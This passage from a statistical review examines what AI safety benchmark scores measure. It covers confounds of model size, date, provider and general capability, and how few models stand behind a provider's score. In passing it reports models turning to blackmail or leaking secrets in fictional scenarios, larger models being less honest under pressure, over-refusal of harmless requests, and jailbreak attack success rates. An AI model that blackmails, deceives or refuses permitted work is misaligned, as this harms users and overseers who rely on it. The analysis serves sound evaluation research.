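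Surprisingly, the regression put the variation between families at practically zero. The researchers conclude that size and recency largely explain the differences between the open-weight families, and that each developer's own training practices explain little. They add that this evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive because it comes from only four families. A stronger caution is needed, for three reasons.

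Four families are too few to measure variation between families. Suppose a study had four families of 11 models each, the true difference between any two families was typically about six points at the same size and date, and individual models scattered by 15 points, as they do here. The estimated family variance would be zero in more than a quarter of such studies, and still in about one in 12 if the true differences were twice as large. These are rough calculations for an idealised design. The real design is weaker because its families contain unequal numbers of models and differ in date.

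The date term can also absorb a difference between model families. Llama's average is 11.5 points above the regression's intercept. With a slope of 13 points per standard deviation, the regression can account for that excess if the Llama models are about 0.9 standard deviations older than average. But every Llama base model is from 2024, so an analyst could also attribute the excess to Meta's training. The paper notes that Llama models stayed unsafe even at 70 billion parameters and takes this as a sign that training data and safety methods matter more than size.

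Finally, a family variance of zero means that the model does not adjust for family. Every $u_j$ is then zero, which leaves an ordinary regression on size and date. The published table is consistent with this, as its 42 degrees of freedom equal 45 models minus three coefficients. The effects of −0.105 and −0.130 therefore mix comparisons within and between families, although readers may easily take them for effects within families.

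The researchers repeated the analysis on all 12,150 individual responses and again found similar effects and no family variance. This is a useful check on the calculation, but the responses come from the same 45 models, so it adds no new families.

There is also evidence that model families differ in safety and that their ranking depends on the test. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 open-weight models on four text benchmarks. Three generations of Llama models gave unsafe responses to fewer than 0.12% of toxic prompts about demographic groups, even though Llama was the least safe family when controlling a robot. Each family's tendencies to refuse and to comply stayed much the same across generations and sizes, but with so few models per family, the differences between Llama and Qwen were not statistically significant. The response format may explain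 Llama's opposite results. Nakao and Takemoto cite earlier work in which models that refused harmful requests in conversation refused much less often when they had to answer in structured commands, as the robot required.

The regression can't be used to compare Claude with GPT because it contains no proprietary models, whose sizes are secret. Removing GPT-3.5 Turbo leaves an 18-point gap between the Claude and GPT averages, which could come from Anthropic's safety training, the sizes of the models or the older GPT versions that remain. An analyst could at least rule out the older versions as a cause by comparing Claude only with GPT models released since May 2025.

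### Size within a single family

Comparing models from the same family removes many of the differences between providers. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (Pal, 2026) tested 12 models, including three sizes each of Llama and Qwen. Every model received 400 plain harmful requests and then the same requests inside published adversarial templates. The last column of the table below gives the attack success rate for the requests in templates.

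| Model | Parameters | How Pal ran it | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | locally, compressed | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | locally, compressed | 53.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | hosted service | 17.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | locally, compressed | 70.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | locally, compressed | 51.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 72 billion | hosted service | 12.6% |

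The rate falls steeply with size in both families, and the plain requests gave the same order. But the way the models were served (third column) changes along with their size (second column). Pal ran every model below eight billion parameters on a free cloud computer, with the parameters compressed to four bits each, and reached the larger ones through hosted services. Those services may have had their own filters, and they used different settings for randomness in word choice. Pal acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of serving method. Running one model both ways would be the decisive check.

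Some of the evidence survives this objection. The two smallest models in each family ran the same way, and the rate still fell by 12 points from Llama's one billion parameters to three billion, and by 20 points from Qwen's 0.5 billion to seven billion. Both drops are larger than chance would explain with 400 prompts per model. The much larger drops, of 36 and 39 points, occur exactly where the method of serving changes. For Qwen, the decline per tenfold increase in size more than doubles at that point, from about 17 points to 38. For Llama it hardly changes, at about 25 and 27 points, but there the large model also belongs to a slightly older generation. Size therefore seems to matter among very small models facing this kind of attack, and how much it matters above seven billion parameters remains unclear. (Pal also found that the judge was less reliable on the models with the highest rates.)

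Two models in Pal's test did not fit the pattern. Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, had a rate of 25.4%, half that of the larger Qwen 7B. Mixtral, with 47 billion, had a rate of 41.0%. Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each word, about 13 billion in this case. By that count it is a much smaller model, and its result is less odd. An analyst who regresses safety on size has to choose between total parameters and parameters used per word. DeepSeek V3.2, the largest model in the hospital study, has 685 billion in total and uses 37 billion per word.

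The effect of model size can also depend on the generation. *CAVEAT* (2026) tests AI agents that shop on websites designed to steer them towards a worse purchase. At low reasoning effort, the smallest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models bought the best option in none of the tasks, the middle one in 11.7% and the largest in 51.7%. All three sizes of the older GPT-5 scored zero. A single coefficient for size would average a large effect in GPT-5.6 with no detectable effect in GPT-5.

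### Studies that found no effect of size

Pal's review of earlier work includes results that don't fit the steep decline. HarmBench, which introduced a widely used set of harmful requests, tested families of models from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters and found no link between size and robustness within a family. In a study of models derived from DeepSeek, the success rate of one automated attack rose with size, from about 33% at 1.5 billion parameters to 55% at 32 billion. These studies covered larger models than most of Pal's and used other attacks, so the results can all be correct.

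Other null results are weaker evidence than they seem. In *SAGE*, Jindal, Shrawgi and colleagues (2025) ran 6,300 simulated conversations with seven models. They found no apparent trend in safety with model size but clear differences between families, with Llama 2 the safest. Six of the models had between 3.8 and about 47 billion parameters. The seventh was GPT-4o, which they treat as the largest, although OpenAI has not published its size. Seven models from four families are too few to reveal anything but a very strong trend.

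*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a public competition in which almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules. It found only a limited correlation between an agent's robustness and its size or capability. The competition produced far more data than most safety tests, but most of the companies involved do not publish model sizes, so the evidence on size is mainly a comparison of GPT-4o with GPT-4.5. The paper describes GPT-4.5 as ten times larger but not proportionally more robust. Its chart of all the models uses a benchmark score in place of size.

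*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) found that the number of parameters had no effect on how often models refused politically sensitive requests. An eight-billion-parameter Llama refused the most, and the paper attributes the differences to each developer's safety methods. These refusal rates don't measure safety, because a good model should answer many politically sensitive requests.

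*Cross-Platform Evaluation of Large Language Model Safety in Pediatric Consultations* (Zolfaghari, 2026) reports that a smaller model was safer than a larger one. Zolfaghari put 300 questions from worried parents to three models and scored the responses from 0 to 15, where higher is safer. Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters averaged 10.36, while Llama 3.3 with 70 billion averaged 9.70. Zolfaghari calls this a scale paradox and concludes that safety depends more on training than on size.

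The paradox comes from 24 responses that never existed. The hosting service turned away 24 of the 300 requests to the larger model because of heavy traffic, and the study gave each of these a safety score of zero. Over the 276 responses that the model did produce, its average is

$$\frac{9.70\times 300}{276}\approx 10.54,$$

which is higher than the smaller model's 10.36. The share of responses that refer parents to a professional reverses in the same way, from 91.3% to about 99%, against 98.7% for the smaller model. The paper says that leaving out the failures gave qualitatively identical conclusions, but the published averages do not allow that. The larger model's corrected lead is small enough to be chance, so the study is best read as a tie. Scoring a failed request as zero is reasonable for a hospital that needs a reliable service. It measures the service's capacity, though, and says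 nothing about whether larger models give less safe advice.

### Newer models of the same size

An analyst who wants the effect of date alone can look for two generations of the same size. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, has such a pair in two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters each, versions 3.5 and 3.8. Both attempted the same 812 combinations of a task and a software set-up, four times each. The published counts show how often each version's work was compromised at least once:

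| | Newer version compromised | Newer version not compromised |
|---|---|---|
| **Older version compromised** | 388 | 310 |
| **Older version not compromised** | 5 | not relevant to the change |

The older Qwen version was compromised in 698 combinations (86%) and the newer one in 393 (48%). By the same calculation, the rate fell from 56% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 to 25% for Opus 4.8, although nobody outside the company knows whether those two models are the same size. The Qwen pair is about the best evidence that models can become safer without becoming larger. *V³AST-Bench* warns, however, that the comparison does not show which change between the versions was responsible.

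Other comparisons of successive versions give less regular results. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) ran older and newer models from nine product lines through the same 40 scenarios. Grok and GPT got worse, three lines caused less severe harm than before, and the changes in the other four were too small to distinguish from noise. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) measured attack success rates of 19.0% for Gemma 2, 33.7% for Gemma 3 and 12.3% for Gemma 4. Gemma 3 had the highest rate in each of three repetitions, but three repetitions are too few to establish the difference, as the paper notes.

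Given these reversals, the hospital study's effect of −13 points per standard deviation describes a general trend and cannot predict how a given provider's next release will behave.

The sharpest contrast with the hospital study comes from one of its own researchers. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, gave 75 model configurations thousands of dilemmas about which people a self-driving car should spare, and compared their choices with those of millions of human participants. The distance $D$ between a model's preferences and the human average fell with the number of parameters $S$:

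$$D\propto S^{-0.10}.$$

A model with ten times as many parameters is about 21% closer to human preferences, since $10^{-0.10}\approx 0.79$. Adding release date to a regression that already included size did not improve the fit ($p=0.76$). In the hospital study, by contrast, date had a slightly larger effect than size.

A lack of data may partly explain the contrast. About 95% of the models in the dilemma study came out in 2024 or 2025. For models of a given size, the date coefficient and its standard error are consistent with anything from an 8% improvement per year to a 14% deterioration. Takemoto advises caution for the same reason.

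The two studies also measure different things. Developers train models to refuse harmful instructions and have improved that training over time. Takemoto chose the car dilemmas partly because developers were unlikely to have trained for them. If newer models have had better safety training, they should do better on refusals but not on the dilemmas, which is what the two studies found. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the studies also tested different sets of models.

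Takemoto suggests that newer models may instead be better mainly because they are larger. Size would then mediate the effect of date on the outcome. The regression would correctly show no effect of date at a fixed size, but a buyer who chose a newer model would still get a better one on average.

### Safer, or only quicker to refuse?

Nakao and Takemoto also measured over-refusal, the share of harmless instructions that a model refused, since a model that refused everything would have a violation rate of zero. They had GPT-5.4 write the harmless instructions by rewriting each of the 270 harmful ones. Across all 72 models, the rank correlation between the violation rate and over-refusal was −0.099, which is indistinguishable from zero. Al Hasan and Biswas also found no relation between the two across their 21 models, with a correlation of −0.032.

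Within the Claude and Gemini families, however, the correlations were −0.893 and −0.821, so the versions that broke fewer rules also tended to refuse more harmless instructions. Some other models in the table did badly on both measures. A small Llama 3.2, for example, refused 57% of the harmless instructions and broke the rules on more than 60% of the harmful ones. Mixing such models with Claude and Gemini hides the trade-off within those two families.

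With only seven models per family, the estimates are imprecise. Rough 95% intervals run from −0.43 to −0.98 for Claude and from −0.18 to −0.97 for Gemini. The researchers also chose these two families because they had already noticed a pattern there, and they report no such figures for the others. Still, the trade-off complicates any statement about newer models. The two newest Claude models for which the paper gives figures, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, refused 33.5% and 25.9% of the harmless instructions, more than other Claude models did. At Google, refusal rates fell from 46.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 34.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to much lower rates for later versions. Some of the apparent trend in safety may come from providers changing how cautious they want their models to be.

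*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which evaluated eight models that can process images, found that updated GPT and Claude models gave far fewer default refusals than their predecessors. Its harmfulness scale places refusals in the lowest category, so when a model starts to answer more requests, its harmfulness rating can only stay the same or rise, even if all of the new answers are careful.

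### What overlap and secrecy leave unanswered

Statisticians call it collinearity when two explanatory factors move together, so that a regression cannot reliably divide an effect between them. Its cost has a simple formula. With date measured in standard deviations, the variance of the estimated date effect from $n$ models is approximately

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\beta_{\text{date}})=\frac{\sigma^2}{(n-1)(1-R^2)},$$

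where $\sigma^2$ is the residual variance and $R^2$ is the share of the variation in date that the other factors in the regression predict. If $R^2$ is 0.9, an analyst needs ten times as many models for the same precision. If it is 1, as it was for the large and small models of Alder and Birch, no number of models is enough.

Size and date are barely correlated among the 45 models in the hospital study, because the researchers included small recent models as well as large old ones. If the two were unrelated, the formula would give a standard error of $0.148/\sqrt{44}\approx 0.022$ for each effect. The published standard errors are only slightly larger, at 0.025 for size and 0.023 for date.

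Date and family are more closely connected. If the regression gave each family its own baseline, the effect of date could be estimated only from comparisons within families. The Llama models span only a few months, apart from versions that other developers retrained, so most of the information would come from Qwen and Gemma. The researchers describe Qwen's trend over time as less pronounced or irregular. The comparison needs models that break the pattern, such as a recent Llama or an old Claude, and more prompts would not make up for their absence. Researchers can't test a closed model after its provider retires it, which is why Pal had to leave out Google's Gemini 1.5, but anyone with a copy of an old open-weight model can still test it.

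Undisclosed sizes cause a different problem, because an analyst cannot adjust for a factor that nobody has measured. If an analysis leaves size out, the apparent effect of date becomes

$$\beta_{\text{date}}+r\,\beta_{\text{size}},$$

where $r$ is the correlation between size and date and both are in standard deviations. As an illustration, suppose that the open-weight effects also held for proprietary models. If newer proprietary models tended to be larger, with $r=0.5$, the apparent effect of date would be $-13-5=-18$ points. If providers had instead moved towards smaller, cheaper models, with $r=-0.5$, it would be about −8 points. Outsiders do not know which of these is closer to the truth, so the improvement over time among proprietary models could reflect better safety training, larger models or both.

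The 49-point gap between the proprietary and open-weight medians has the same ambiguity. Date explains only part of it, since proprietary models had lower violation rates than open-weight models across the whole period. The rest could come from size, safety training or filters that a company runs around its model, and no regression on public data can separate these causes. Takemoto's dilemma study used published estimates in place of the missing proprietary model sizes. Random errors in such estimates make the effect of size look smaller than it is, and some of that effect can be wrongly attributed to related factors, such as date or provider.

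## Does a safety score measure safety or general capability?

Larger and newer models tend to know more, reason better and follow instructions more accurately. A safety test that rewards these abilities will rank a capable model above a weak one even if the capable model received no extra safety work. Other tests favor weak models by giving them credit for avoiding harm that they were unable to do. Anyone who wants to judge a provider's safety work therefore needs to know how much of a score is due to general capability.

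### Correlating safety with capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) introduced a simple method for testing whether a safety score measures safety or general capability. The title means presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

They began with a table $B$ of results, with one row for each of 26 chat models and one column for each of 12 capability benchmarks, on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled every column to have mean 0 and variance 1. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the columns on which the models differ most. If $v_j$ is the weight of benchmark $j$, and the squared weights add up to 1, the capability score of model $i$ is

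$$c_i=\sum_{j=1}^{12} B_{ij}\,v_j.$$

This single number captured 70.8% of the variation in the table. If the weights were equal, Llama 3 70B's score of 4.58 would put it about 1.3 standard deviations above average on a typical benchmark. The smallest Qwen 1.5 model, at −7.56, would be about 2.2 below average.

Finally, Ren and colleagues tested the same models on a safety benchmark, scored so that higher is safer, and calculated the rank correlation between the safety and capability scores. They call any correlation below 0.40 low, and a negative one means that more capable models tend to score worse on the safety benchmark. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other.

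| Safety benchmark | What a high score requires | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, questions settled by the text | answering correctly despite stereotypes | 0.77 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | saying that nobody can tell | −0.37 |
| Adversarial prompts written by people | not giving a harmful response | −0.31 |
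| Sycophancy | not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

About half of the benchmarks in the study were closely tied to capability. A benchmark's topic doesn't reliably indicate whether it is one of them. For example, one part of BBQ, a test of social bias, was closely tied to capability and the other was not. The study covered 26 open-weight models from 2023 and 2024, so its figures are now mainly of historical interest.

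### What later studies confirmed and changed

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with 53 models from 31 families and 48 usable benchmarks. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly correlated with capability tests than with each other. The correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. The main findings held for models released before October 2024 and for later ones, so the problem was not limited to the models in the first study.

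Refusal tests were an exception, because they measured something distinct from capability. Some test whether models refuse harmful requests, and others test whether they also refuse harmless ones. Models that did well on one kind strongly tended to do badly on the other.

The study also examined BBQ accuracy, often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model. It correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, by an average of 0.15. Desai and colleagues suggest that a model may fail an ambiguous question through poor reasoning as easily as through prejudice. The 2024 results point to a different explanation, since capable models did somewhat worse on the ambiguous questions and much better on the settled ones. Overall accuracy may correlate with reasoning mainly because it includes the settled questions.

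Researchers have also built tests that measure safety separately from capability. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) distinguishes honesty (whether a model under pressure states what it believes) from accuracy (whether its beliefs are correct). Across 27 models, training compute correlated at 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. A test that scored only whether statements were correct would have shown the larger models improving.

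Results for AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, are much less settled. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, reran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models and measured capability with two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA. One benchmark, R-Judge, asks a model to label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Its headline score, which rewards finding the unsafe records, had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU. The share of safe records that the model labelled correctly had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU, although both scores come from the same responses. Whether R-Judge measures capability therefore depends on which score the analyst uses.

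### High scores without safety work

A correlation between capability and a safety score does not alone show that capability raises the score, because the providers with the most capable models may also do the most safety work. Experiments that change how a given model is used are better evidence. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran one such experiment as a baseline in *InvThink*. They told models to reason step by step before answering, which is a common way to improve performance on many kinds of tasks and involves no safety training.

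With this instruction, Qwen 2.5 7B's score on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test, rose from 73% to 76%, but its free-form responses to harmful requests about medicine, law and finance became slightly more harmful (from 3.38 to 3.50 on a scale from 1 to 5). Qwen 3 8B gained seven points on SafetyBench and its free-form responses improved slightly, but it took harmful actions in a simulated company at least as often as before (10% of trials, against 7%). Gemma 7B's SafetyBench score fell by three points. A general aid to reasoning therefore raised the safety scores of two of the three models without consistently making them behave more safely.

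Some metrics can be changed to remove the part that rewards capability. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says that it is 70% sure. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what turned out to be true, for which lower is better. With $p$ as the actual share of correct answers at a given level of confidence, the score splits into two parts:

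$$\text{Brier score}=\text{calibration error}+E\left[p(1-p)\right].$$

Suppose one model is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time, and another is always 90% sure and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, and their Brier scores differ (0.24 and 0.09) only because the second model is more accurate. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between accuracy and the Brier score (reversed so that higher is better), but only 0.20 when they used calibration error alone. They prefer redesigning metrics in this way to setting rules for how to use the old ones, since researchers and companies have often ignored such rules.

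### Safe because it did not understand

A model can also avoid doing harm because it is incompetent. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, studied this in agents that operate a phone. They collected 700 moments when the next action determines whether harm occurs. In one, the user has asked for a song that requires a paid subscription. The safe action is to ask the user first, and the unsafe one is to subscribe. An agent that does neither, for example by tapping an irrelevant part of the screen, also spends no money.

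| Agent | Safe action | Unsafe action | Neither | Safe share of the first two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.0% | 10.4% | 27.6% | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.9% | 7.9% | 34.2% | 88.0% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 37.3% | 24.6% | 38.2% | 60.3% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% | 66.7% |
| GELab-Zero 4B | 10.5% | 41.5% | 48.0% | 20.2% |

Judged only by unsafe actions, AutoGLM ranks second-safest of the eight agents in the study, just ahead of Gemini. This is mostly because it took neither the safe nor the unsafe action. Across the eight agents, performance on ordinary phone tasks correlated at 0.91 with taking one of these two actions, but only at 0.24 with choosing the safe one over the unsafe one.

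The researchers then took the screenshots away from a group of agents at 200 of these moments. This isn't a safety measure, but it cut unsafe actions by about two-thirds, from 13.0% to 4.1%. The share of "neither" rose from 35.3% to 77.0%.

The last column of the table addresses this problem by leaving out the moments at which an agent did neither, but each agent is then scored on a different set of moments. At 102 harder moments, where the agent had to choose between two buttons, AutoGLM never took either relevant action, so its 66.7% comes entirely from the other moments. GELab-Zero scored 65.0% on those 102 moments but 20.2% overall, because it did worst when it had to refuse a harmful instruction outright. The mix of moments affects these scores just as the mix of model sizes affected the two providers' averages, so all three rates should be reported.

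AgentHarm, one of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues reran, has a similar weakness. It measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so it counts a failed attempt as safe. Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score of 18 models and the second-lowest GPQA result. Failure is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because Mistral Nemo had the lowest GPQA result and a poor AgentHarm score. After adjustment for capability, AgentHarm scores also correlated at 0.72 with results on a separate test of adversarial prompts, although the 95% interval is wide (0.17 to 0.97).

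Models can also earn credit for incoherent responses. Shaik, Li and Luo (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested 26 small models with up to four billion parameters. On several common benchmarks, the judge gives 1 for a safe response, 0 for a harmful one and 0.5 for anything in between, including gibberish. A model that produced only gibberish would therefore score 50%, higher than the 40% scored by a model that understood every request, refused 40% of them and complied with the rest.

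On HarmBench, the AI judge gave half marks to 55% of the responses from 16 of these models. Shaik and colleagues recalculated the rankings with half marks raised, lowered or left out, and the typical model's rank varied by more than seven places. On a set of short, plainly unsafe prompts, where only 6% of responses got half marks, it varied by less than one place. They suggest multiplying each score by the share of responses that received a clear verdict. This would give the gibberish model zero, but it would also penalise a model that avoids a harmful request without openly refusing it, because HarmBench gives half marks for that too.

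Incomprehension is not always the main influence on a safety score. The smallest models in Pal's tests complied with harmful requests most often, so they evidently understood the requests well enough to comply. Incomprehension matters most when the harmful act is difficult, as it is for agents, or when the model can barely write.

### Should an analyst adjust for capability?

Ren and colleagues argue that providers should claim progress on safety only when a model's safety improves by more than its capability would predict. They also say safety researchers should work on problems that won't disappear as models become more capable. On this view, capability is a confounder, as size can be in a comparison of providers' safety practices.

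For someone deciding whether to use a model, its capability is part of what they would get. If a more capable model gives safer medical advice because it has more medical knowledge, patients benefit whether or not a safety team contributed. Capability then mediates the effect of model choice on the outcome, so adjusting for it would remove a real advantage.

Greater capability can also make a model less safe. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2, an early and very weak model, because it can produce harmful outputs that GPT-2 could not, such as help with designing weapons. Counting violations does not capture this difference if the judge treats useless and useful harmful responses alike.

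An example with two invented models, Cedar and Elm, shows how much depends on the question. On a capability scale from 0 to 10, Cedar scores 8 and Elm scores 2. Cedar's violation rate is 14% and Elm's is 30%. Suppose that, among many other models, the violation rate falls by five points for each unit of capability:

$$\text{expected violation rate}=50-5c.$$

Cedar does four points worse than its expected rate of 10%, and Elm does ten points better than its expected rate of 40%. Suppose also that half of Cedar's violations would actually help someone cause harm, but only a tenth of Elm's would.

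| Question | Cedar | Elm | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model breaks the rules less often in use? | 14% | 30% | Cedar |
| Which does better than its capability predicts? | 4 points worse | 10 points better | Elm |
| Which gives fewer responses that would really help with harm? | 7% | 3% | Elm |

A company worried about embarrassing responses should choose Cedar. An official comparing providers' safety work has some reason to prefer Elm's provider, and someone concerned with misuse might prefer Elm itself.

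The adjusted order is also the most fragile of the three, because it depends on the slope of the line. Cedar leads by 16 points before adjustment, and the models are six units of capability apart, so Elm ranks higher only if the slope is steeper than $16/6\approx2.7$ points per unit. With a slope of two points per unit, Cedar would still lead by four points. The adjustment also assumes that the line fits at both ends of the scale, where there may be few models to compare.

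Adjusting for capability can mislead even for the question about safety work, because it hides any damage that safety training does to a model's ability, as in the earlier example of two training methods. It is better to adjust for the computing power used in the main training run, which is fixed before safety training begins. Ren and colleagues also calculated correlations with estimated computing power for 21 of their models, and most were close to the correlations with capability. Outsiders do not have the computing power figures for many proprietary models.

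### How far to trust the correlations

The correlation between a safety score and capability depends on which models are included. The 26 models of 2024 ranged from half a billion to 180 billion parameters, a wide range that makes a strong correlation more likely. A buyer choosing among the best current models faces a much narrower range, in which capability may be a poor predictor of safety. The correlation also depends on the type of model. On a free-form version of TruthfulQA, truthfulness correlated with capability at 0.75 among base models, which have had no training as chatbots, and at 0.33 among chat models.

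Small samples can produce correlations that mostly disappear when more models are tested. When Wang and colleagues tested nine models, the correlation between MMLU and correctly labelling harmless records was 0.85. With 20 models, it fell to the 0.16 reported above. In another test, models could resort to blackmail or leak secrets in fictional scenarios. Among the first 21 models, the more capable ones tended to behave worse (a correlation of −0.44), but the correlation weakened to −0.16 when the researchers expanded the set to 40. That change could itself be due to chance.

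Related models make a sample look larger than it is. The 26 chat models in *Safetywashing* came from eight developers, and eight of them were sizes of Qwen 1.5. If all 26 were independent, the correlation of −0.31 for adversarial prompts would have a rough 95% interval from −0.63 to 0.08. If they carried only as much information as eight independent models, the interval would widen to −0.83 to 0.50. TruthfulQA's interval would still be entirely positive with eight models, from 0.25 to 0.96, so the strong correlations are much more reliable than the weak ones. Desai and colleagues partly account for related models by resampling whole families when they calculate their intervals.

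A correlation across developers may also not hold within any one of them. Among six developers with at least four models each, Wang and colleagues found that the correlation between capability and safety varied in sign, averaging −0.14 for the blackmail scenarios and 0.26 for adversarial prompts. Models with similar capability scores also differed in safety from one developer to another. Similarly, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the strength of safeguards varies hugely between providers. But Wang and colleagues had only a few models per developer, so chance alone would produce some of the differences they found.

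Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice, tended to rank models similarly, and that shared format predicted similar rankings better than shared subject did. Some of the correlation between a multiple-choice safety test and multiple-choice capability tests may therefore reflect skill at answering multiple-choice questions.

Ren and colleagues warn that a low correlation with capability does not make a safety benchmark good, since scoring models by tossing coins would also give a correlation near zero. A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful. If safety and capability scores have a linear correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation of safety scores among equally capable models is still $\sqrt{1-0.8^2}=0.6$ times that among all models, so one provider can score much better than another at the same level of capability. Such a benchmark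 can also compare two training methods applied to the same starting model, provided that the researchers check whether either method changed the model's capability.

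## How many models stand behind a provider's score?

A tester can send a model as many prompts as time and money allow, but can only test the models a provider has released. If a tester sends 2,000 prompts to each of a provider's four models, the provider's average is based on 8,000 responses, but the sample size for a claim about the provider is still four.

Suppose an invented provider, Hazel, has four models with violation rates of 10%, 14%, 22% and 34%, each from 2,000 prompts. The average is 20%. A 95% interval that allows only for random variation in the responses runs from 19.1% to 20.9%, which looks very precise. But the four rates have a standard deviation $s$ of 10.6 points, and the standard error of an average over $m$ models is

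$$\frac{s}{\sqrt m}=\frac{10.6}{\sqrt 4}=5.3.$$

With only four models, the 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors in each direction, from about 3% to 37%.

The narrow interval is the right one for the average of these four models. A claim about Hazel's safety practice requires the wide interval, because the claim should also hold for other models that Hazel could have built with that practice. Using ten times as many prompts would shrink the narrow interval to about a third of its width but barely change the wide one. NIST distinguishes between a benchmark's fixed questions and the wider population of similar questions, and the same distinction applies to models.

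Published intervals are usually the narrow kind. For *Proprietary Problems*, a report from the networking company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) sent 2,006 single prompts to each of 15 models, and the widest resulting interval was ±2.11 points. They count prompts as their sample, or separate attacks in longer conversations, so their intervals help a reader judge whether two models differ, but not how much a provider's next model might differ from its last.

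### How much does another model from the same provider add?

Even Hazel's wide interval may be too narrow, because it treats the four models as independent. Models from one provider often share training data, methods or weights, so a weakness in one is likely to appear in the others. Suppose that $n$ models have scores with the same variance $\sigma^2$, and that any two of the scores have a correlation of $r$. The variance of their average adds up $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances:

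$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar y)=\frac{n\sigma^2+n(n-1)r\sigma^2}{n^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+(n-1)r\right].$$

The average of $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent models would have a variance of $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

Ten models correlated at 0.5 carry as much information as $10/5.5\approx1.8$ independent ones.

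| Number of models | Effective number at $r=0.2$ | At $r=0.5$ | At $r=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| No limit | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

However many models a provider adds, the effective number never exceeds $1/r$.

The right value of $r$ depends on the claim. If an analyst asks whether closed models are safer than open ones, or larger models safer than smaller ones, each provider is one draw from a population of providers, and everything its models have in common counts towards $r$. If the analyst compares two named providers, the level shared by all of a provider's models is what the analyst wants to measure, so only additional similarity counts, such as similarity among models of one generation. If one generation's training happened to go well, its models of every size would benefit, and an analyst who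 tested all of them would learn little more about the next generation than from testing one.

The best evidence that related models fail alike comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a study of knowledge tests and hiring. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. This measure excludes questions that either model got right, which matters because two good models agree on many answers just because both are right.

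When two models on the larger leaderboard both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, against 13% expected by chance. In a regression, a shared developer added 6.6 points to this agreement and a shared underlying architecture added another 7.6. On the smaller leaderboard, average agreement was 60%, against 33% expected by chance, and a shared developer added 2.2 points. In a third dataset, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, the estimate for a shared developer was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

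These company effects are real but small compared with the agreement among models in general. Accurate models tended to make the same mistakes even when they had different developers and architectures, so models from separate companies are not fully independent either. When two Llama models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time, probably because one is the other with image processing added. Including both on a leaderboard adds almost no information beyond including one.

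The 0.5 in the example is an illustration, because agreement on wrong answers is a different quantity from $r$ and an error in a knowledge test is not a safety failure. To use the formula, an analyst has to estimate $r$ from the safety scores of several providers with several models each.

### When a provider "explains" 65% of the variation

Failure First, a research programme on the safety of AI that controls physical machines, made one of the strongest published claims about providers. It compared attack success rates for 21 models from 12 providers and reported that the provider explained 65.3% of the variation between models, while parameter count explained 1.1%. From the unrounded figures, it concluded that the provider was 57.5 times as predictive as size, and it advised buyers to ask what the provider did with a model rather than how big it is.

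The 65.3% is a statistic called eta-squared. With $y_i$ as the rate of model $i$, $\bar y_k$ as the average of provider $k$'s $n_k$ models and $\bar y$ as the average of all the models, it is

$$\eta^2=\frac{\sum_k n_k(\bar y_k-\bar y)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}.$$

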